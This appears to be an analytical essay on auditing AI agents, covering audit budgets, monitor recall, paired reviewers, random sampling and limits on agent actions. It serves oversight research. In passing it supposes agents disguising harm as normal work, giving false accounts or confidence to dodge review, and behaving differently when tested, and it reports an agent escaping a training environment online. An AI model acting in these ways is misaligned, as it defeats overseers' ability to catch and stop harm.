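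The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have made this more likely by drawing attention to the overall plan rather than to how the agent carried out each step.

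For the final study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with each entry linked to the full record. They compared it with the original display on a set of answers, half of which were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display.

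The new display made people slightly faster, at 221 seconds per answer instead of 233. It also made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. There was no sign that the new display helped people find more errors, though the study, with 12 participants, may have been too small to detect a real improvement in accuracy.

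The display probably caused some of the false confidence by repeating the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display put a green tick beside that requirement. A summary for auditors should therefore draw on evidence from outside the agent's account, such as the contents of the shopping cart.

### The cost of one audit

In the final study, people spent about four minutes on each answer, under a soft limit of five. With the three shorter summaries, they had averaged between six and a half and nine minutes, including time spent thinking aloud. The programming tasks took 5.8 minutes when participants missed the silent defect and 10.8 when they recognised it. Those times include working with the agent and making repairs, so they don't show that a longer review would have found more defects.

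A moderator may need only 30 seconds for a post. For agents, it makes more sense to count the audit budget in expert hours than in items:

$$\text{harmful actions caught per hour} = \frac{60}{\text{minutes per audit}} \times \text{precision} \times \text{hit rate}.$$

In the earlier example, auditors check 10,000 actions, of which 0.8% are harmful, and catch 70% of the harmful ones. At four minutes each, the audits take 667 hours, or about 12 hours for every harmful action caught. At 10.8 minutes, they take 1,800 hours, or about 32 hours per catch. Faster audits reduce the hours per catch only if the hit rate falls by a smaller percentage than the audit time.

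These estimates are also low for long runs, because the experiments used small tasks. An auditor might have to read most of a run to judge one suspicious action. Other suspicious actions from the same run should then take that auditor less time to judge, so a developer could save hours by grouping actions by run.

### Choosing which work people check

Companies that use agents already limit how much of the work people check. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, including the builders of 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% used human checks and 52% used a language model as a judge.

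Some of the interviewed teams combined the two much as platforms do. The language model scored its confidence in each response, experts checked the low-scoring ones, and the team also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The survey's percentages may not describe agents in general, because it recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, or today's longer-running agents, because it ended in October 2025.

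How much review a system needs depends on how well the score separates good work from bad. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

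$$R = c \times a + (1-c) \times h,$$

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the human gets right.

On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. About 84% of the answers Sonnet 5 gave without review were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

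However, comparing agents at only one target can be misleading. Two other agents had identical accuracy, but the one with the more informative confidence scores needed almost twice as much review. Its scores offered no threshold close to the target, so far more of its answers went to review than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

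They also assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. No human reviewed the answers. By their calculation, Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need them to be right about 80% of the time. People judging Magentic-UI's answers were right 73–77% of the time. If clinical reviewers did no better, only Sonnet 5's arrangement would meet the target.

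Using the agent's confidence to choose what people check makes sense for catching honest mistakes. It would be a poor safeguard against an agent that meant to do harm, because the agent could report high confidence in a harmful action.

### Does oversight wear people out?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more material than its user can read and asks for approval so often that the user stops paying attention to the requests. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice and loses the skill needed to judge it. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as the machine does more of the work.

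Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could also get worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, tired users will reward plans that are easy to approve, and the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must follow as they happen. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. The false confidence in the Magentic-UI study supports that warning.

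The evidence for a long-term loss of skill is less direct. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. The experiments on agents described above observed people too briefly to detect a decline over months, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* got better during the experiment.

The argument is strongest against asking one person to watch everything. Dissanayake and colleagues reply that good oversight doesn't require constant vigilance, as long as people recognise when a closer look is needed. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend treating expert attention as scarce. Under their proposals, software would check anything that doesn't need human judgement, and the agent would need approval only for actions outside set limits. Reviewers would judge related actions together, rotate between tasks and regularly do some work without AI. Planted errors would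 show when reviewers' attention was slipping.

Selective oversight still requires a person or a system to choose the right moments to look closely. A failed check is an obvious one, but auditors can easily miss a defect that produces no visible sign. If a monitor chooses the moments and more than 99% of its alarms are false, as in the earlier example, auditors will face the same stream of routine approvals that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

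### From users to professional auditors

The participants in these experiments acted as users of an agent. Professional auditors might do better, because a developer could hire experts whose job would be to find problems rather than to finish the task. But auditors would know less about what the user wanted. In the aquarium task, for example, Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. A user would know whether that was true, but an auditor would have to find it in the instructions or ask. Participants also changed their minds while the agent was working. An auditor who reads the run later could mistake an authorised change for a violation, or the reverse.

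The faults in these experiments were ordinary mistakes, and deliberate harm could be easier or harder to spot. A harmful action unrelated to the task may stand out more than a missing refund. But an agent trying to hide harm could make it look like normal work and give a false account of what it did. Participants already accepted false entries in Magentic-UI's log when nothing suggested that the agent meant to deceive them, so people could catch a much smaller share of deliberate harm than of honest mistakes.

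## A human audit budget for AI agents, worked through

In the earlier example, an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful. The monitor places 80 of the harmful ones among the 10,000 that auditors can check, and the auditors catch 56. At four minutes each, the audits take 667 hours. A developer could instead spend those hours checking fewer actions more carefully or looking for harm that the monitor misses.

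The figures are invented, and there is little evidence from which to estimate real ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on human oversight of AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. A developer would have to measure its own auditors' performance before relying on any of the totals below.

### A wider search or a second look

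Suppose auditors check only the top 5,000 actions, but two people check each one, and an action is flagged if either of them flags it. Recall at budget falls from 80% to 70%, because ten of the harmful actions are in the lower half of the queue. If the two auditors' mistakes are independent, both miss a harmful action 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The pair's hit rate is then 91%, and they catch 63.7 harmful actions on average. If their mistakes overlap so much that the pair's hit rate is only 78%, they catch 54.6 on average, slightly fewer than the original 56.

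Both plans audit the top 5,000 actions once, which catches 49 of the 70 harmful actions there and misses 21. The developer can use the other 5,000 audits on the lower half of the queue, where auditors would catch seven of the ten harmful actions, or on auditing the top half again. The second audit of the top half is better if it catches more than seven of the 21 that the first one missed. An auditor with independent errors would catch 70% of them, but in the overlapping case the second auditor would catch only 27%.

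Different people can make many of the same errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The gap suggests that many people found the same sentences hard. The raters were not fact-checking specialists, and the figures combine accuracy on true and false sentences, so they don't give a hit rate for auditors.

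An AI model might make a more useful second reviewer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with AI models on 3,957 items from eight datasets, which included unsafe agent plans and deceptive answers. The errors of a three-person committee and a model had a correlation of 0.41, while the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.60. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful actions and their misses have correlation φ, then

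$$\text{chance that both miss} = 0.3^2 + \varphi \times 0.3 \times 0.7.$$

A pair would catch about 55 harmful actions in the top 5,000 at a correlation of 0.60, and about 58 at 0.41. The second look is worthwhile if the correlation is below about 0.52. These totals are rough because Shi and colleagues measured errors of every kind, not just missed harm.

The developer can also have a second auditor review only the most suspicious actions. Suppose 40 of the harmful actions are in the top 1,000 and the first auditor misses 12 of them. The second auditor would catch about three of those 12, even if the two auditors tend to miss the same actions. Using those 1,000 audits at the bottom of the queue instead would catch only one or two harmful actions.

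### Setting audits aside for measurement

None of these plans would reveal a type of harm that the monitor always scores low. Suppose the developer therefore spends 1,500 audits on random actions from outside the queue and 500 on seeded test items, leaving 8,000 for the ranked queue. If recall rises evenly between 5,000 and 10,000 audits, the queue contains 76 harmful actions. Auditors catch about 53 of them, three fewer than before.

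The random sample will almost certainly not make up for those three. Only 24 harmful actions remain outside the queue, and the auditors have about a 2.5% chance of finding any of them. But the sample can reveal a much larger blind spot. If the monitor had missed 2,400 harmful actions instead of 24, the auditors would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

The evidence also accumulates. If the developer repeats the sample for each million of the next 19 million actions and auditors still find nothing, the 95% upper bound on missed harm falls to about 140 actions per million, after allowing for the 70% hit rate. The samples can be combined only if the agent, its tasks and the monitor stay much the same, so samples taken before a major update to the agent are weak evidence about the new version.

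The 500 seeded items measure the auditors' hit rate to within about four percentage points. They replace items that would have included one real harmful action, so the auditors make 0.7 fewer catches. Raising the hit rate for real harm by one point would make up for that loss. In the letter-search experiment, the hit rate for the most heavily seeded letter rose by about eight points, and the same rise here would add six catches. The benefit for the other letter was uncertain, so the gain depends on how closely the seeded items resemble the harm that agents do.

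| Use of 10,000 audits | Harmful actions that reach auditors | Hit rate | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions checked once | 80 | 70% | 56.0 |
| 5,000 checked twice, independent errors | 70 | 91% | 63.7 |
| 5,000 checked twice, overlapping errors | 70 | 78% | 54.6 |
| 8,000 checked once, 1,500 random, 500 seeded | 76 | 70% | 53.2 |

The last plan has the lowest total, but it is the only one that tests either of the assumptions behind the totals. If the monitor's real recall were 20%, for example, a developer using one of the other plans would just see fewer catches and might conclude that the agent was safe.

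### One harmful act or many

Catching 56% of harmful actions can be enough for some kinds of harm and far too little for others. Suppose an agent leaks a few customer records at a time, and auditors catch each leak with probability 0.56, independently of the others. The chance that they catch at least one of five leaks is

$$1 - 0.44^5 \approx 98\%.$$

On average, the agent would have leaked fewer than two times by the time the auditors caught a leak. If the agent instead deletes the only copy of a database, the auditors have one chance to catch the deletion, and they miss it 44% of the time.

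The 98% depends on independence, which is doubtful when the same agent does the same thing five times. If the leaks look alike, the monitor may put all of them in the queue or none. With an 80% chance that it recognises the type, and a separate 70% chance that an auditor catches each leak in the queue, the chance of at least one catch is

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.3^5) \approx 80\%.$$

If the auditors also recognise either all the leaks or none, the chance is only 56%, the same as for a single leak, however many leaks there are.

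No division of the 10,000 audits comes close to reliably preventing the irreversible deletion. To let only 1% of such acts escape, recall and hit rate would both have to be about 99.5%. The developer could bypass the monitor by requiring approval for every deletion of a database. If the million actions included 2,000 of these, having two auditors check each one would use 4,000 audits. The escape rate would fall to 9% if the auditors' errors were independent and 22% if they overlapped, which is a large improvement but still too high for something that must not happen even once.

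### How agents differ from posts

Former moderators and platform staff have begun to compare content moderation with AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI safety debate can learn from the techlash* argues that AI safety should build on the experience of trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on platforms, but acknowledges that the most advanced models raise new technical problems. Auditing agents is easier than moderating posts in some ways and harder in others.

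Removing a post late still limits the harm it does, but a developer has to hold an agent's irreversible action until someone approves it. Manheim and Homewood distinguish *control*, which stops or limits a system before or while it acts, from *oversight*, which often finds and corrects failures afterwards. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if some form of control is available to act on its findings.

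If the developer held each of the 10,000 actions in the queue for a four-minute audit, the agents would wait at least 667 hours in total, almost all of it for audits of harmless actions. Pressure to shorten the wait could also turn approval into a formality. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who only confirms a decision the system has already made gives it just the appearance of oversight.

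The faster agents act, the more it matters whether their actions are held for review or reviewed later. G2, a software marketplace, describes how a trust and safety leader at Uber fought automated fraud years before AI agents were common. The fraudulent programs acted faster than human reviewers could respond, and the harm had already occurred by the time suspicious clusters of rides appeared in the data.

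A platform's posts come from millions of unrelated people, while many agents may be copies of one model. Finding a fault in one copy is therefore more useful, because the other copies probably share it. The developer can search every copy's logs for the same behaviour and retrain the model once. But if the monitor misses a fault in one copy, it will probably miss it in all of them. An update could also introduce a fault in every copy on the same day, and last month's base rate would then be no guide to this month's.

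Moderators also learn from how posts spread. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, reports that classifiers of words and images were easy to evade and that patterns of behaviour were far more reliable. A misinformation classifier could largely ignore what a post said and rely on how fast people reshared it. Most chatbot conversations involve one user and one model, so these network signals are largely missing, although companies can still compare behaviour across accounts. An agent working alone on a task also leaves no pattern of resharing, so its monitor has to rely more on the agent's actions.

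In both fields, reviewers can disagree about what a rule means. Dave Willner was one of Facebook's first moderators and later head of trust and safety at OpenAI. In his Harvard talk *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), he described 12 full-time employees who had classified child sexual abuse material for a year. They agreed only about 40% of the time when they sorted the same material without talking to each other. He argued that platforms find it harder to sort posts consistently than to decide what their values are.

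Some harmful agent actions are easier to agree on. Few people would defend an agent that deleted a customer database against the user's wishes. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether the user wanted it deleted, which may depend on a vague instruction from several hours earlier. Developers can reduce this problem by having users state in advance what an agent may do, whereas a platform can't ask the author of every ambiguous joke to state their intent in advance.

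The developer has much better records, too. A moderator may see only a post and a few replies, while an auditor can often read the instructions, every command and its result. The developer can also rerun the task in an isolated copy of the system. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of five, 20 reruns have about a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Reruns are less reliable if the model recognises a test and behaves differently, which *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists as a common problem.

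Being able to pause an agent is another advantage, provided the pause works. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have contained it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The measures in the table would count this as a catch, even though an agent that acts every ten seconds would take about 900 more actions in that time.

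OpenAI has since described a central system that can stop models across its research infrastructure. *Control Room* reports that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, during which an agent working at the same pace could take three or four actions. The system is also designed to stop output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time before an alert or the time a person takes to decide, which could now be the longest parts of the delay.

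### The case for more auditors

If a developer has money for one improvement, the simplest choice is to hire more auditors. Doubling the staff would let two auditors check each of the 10,000 actions, which would take another 667 hours. They would catch 73 harmful actions if their errors were independent and 62 if their errors overlapped. Each additional catch would take about 40 hours in the first case and 104 in the second. At $100 an hour, that is roughly $4,000 to $10,000, which is cheap if a harmful action could destroy a company's records.

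The Twitter audit gives this view some support. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that software could already rank hateful tweets well enough to guide reviewers, so the main limit was the number of reviewers. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that moderation involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's values, and argues that AI "can only look backward". When an agent causes a new kind of harm, someone might likewise need to decide what an old rule should mean in that case.

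Willner is much less hopeful about hiring. Moderators get tired and bored, remember the rules only approximately, and leave when they find better work. Even on Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams, he said, people stayed about nine months on average. Agent auditors would probably have better pay and more interesting work, but they would also need much longer training, so each departure would be a bigger loss. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors and that people have to supervise agents while they work, so extra auditors who only check finished work might add less than these totals suggest.

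### The case for better monitors

No number of auditors can catch more than 80 harmful actions in the example's queue. If a better monitor placed 95 harmful actions in the top 5,000, two auditors per action would catch 86 if their errors were independent and 74 if their errors overlapped. Even 74 is slightly more than doubling the staff would catch under the most favourable assumption, and it takes no extra audit hours.

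Language models make such improvements more plausible. Willner explained that older classifiers copy the decisions of human moderators and may need tens of thousands of new examples whenever a policy changes. A language model can read the new policy and apply it immediately. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, he and his colleagues at OpenAI had a version that agreed with his decisions more than 90% of the time. A developer could similarly rewrite a monitor's instructions after auditors find a new type of harm.

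However, agreement with one expert on posts is a weaker test than finding rare harm in a million actions. The gain could also shrink if agents changed their behaviour, as people on platforms do, and only continued sampling would show the drop. So the 1,500 random audits are still needed even with a better monitor.

### The case for AI auditors

An AI auditor could read far more than 10,000 actions in full and pass only the verdicts it is unsure of to people. The most encouraging evidence for this is Jain and colleagues' test of fact-checking, in which the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had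 found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Another of Willner's arguments for AI reviewers is that a model's biases stay the same long enough for engineers to study and correct them, whereas the biases of a human workforce change whenever people leave. A model can also record a reason for every decision. He claimed that people can use these reasons to improve the instructions, but not that the reasons show how the model decided.

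Shi and colleagues' broader test is less encouraging. Human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and reviewers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

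The difference between the two studies probably comes from how well the AI's confidence predicted its errors. Jain and colleagues studied one task, using a model whose confidence was fairly accurate, and chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Shi and colleagues needed rules that worked across very different tasks. A developer could therefore hope for a gain on one well-understood kind of agent work, but shouldn't expect a rule fitted to that work to succeed on other kinds.

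Showing people the AI's answers did not solve the problem. On items that Sonnet got wrong, human committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers from the model. On unsafe agent plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% when people saw possible answers, and to 84.9% when a model divided up the task and filled in some of the answers. Accuracy on safe plans rose. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, but missing more unsafe plans is the wrong kind of error for an auditor to make.

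How the developer presents the AI's work therefore matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues got their best result by showing raters evidence without a verdict, though this stopped helping as the raters gained practice. An AI auditor could point people to the relevant commands and file changes in a log, and show its verdict only after they had recorded their own.

### The case for limits on agents

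Limits on what an agent may do don't depend on anyone noticing harm in time. A developer can deny it access to the only copy of a database, cap its spending, or run it in an isolated system. Manheim and Homewood give examples from older technology, such as autopilots that crews may use only at certain speeds and altitudes, and infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges. For AI, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes combining monitoring with isolated environments and safeguards that block actions.

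A cap on volume can protect the auditors as well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers keep getting more material than they can handle, and that the remedy is to limit what enters the queue. It cites a large preprint server that in 2026 began limiting each person to two submissions a month. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same problem *oversight saturation* and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails. For example, auditors may still approve 10,000 actions on schedule after they have stopped reading them properly.

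*Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues for intervening even earlier, by putting most of the investment into training models to behave well and using checks on their output as a last resort. Better training would reduce the number of harmful actions before any monitor saw them. If it cut them from 100 to 50 and the audits still caught 56%, 22 would escape instead of 44. But auditors might miss a larger share of harmful actions once they became rarer, and training can't guarantee that an agent will never take the rare harmful action that matters most.

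How much a limit adds depends on which harm it stops. Suppose limits block 50 of the 100 harmful actions. If those 50 were as hard to catch as the others, auditors would catch 28 of the remaining 50, bringing the total stopped or caught to 78. If the limits blocked only blatant actions that auditors would have caught anyway, the total would stay at 56. A developer should therefore aim the limits first at irreversible acts and at harm that auditors tend to miss.

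The drawback of fixed limits is that they make an agent less useful. Manheim and Homewood note that such limits suffice without human judgement only when designers can specify every relevant situation in advance, which is realistic for a pump but not for a general-purpose agent. An agent that can't delete files can't clean up a full disk, and one that can't send messages can't arrange a meeting. Each exception the developer grants for such work adds actions that someone may have to audit.
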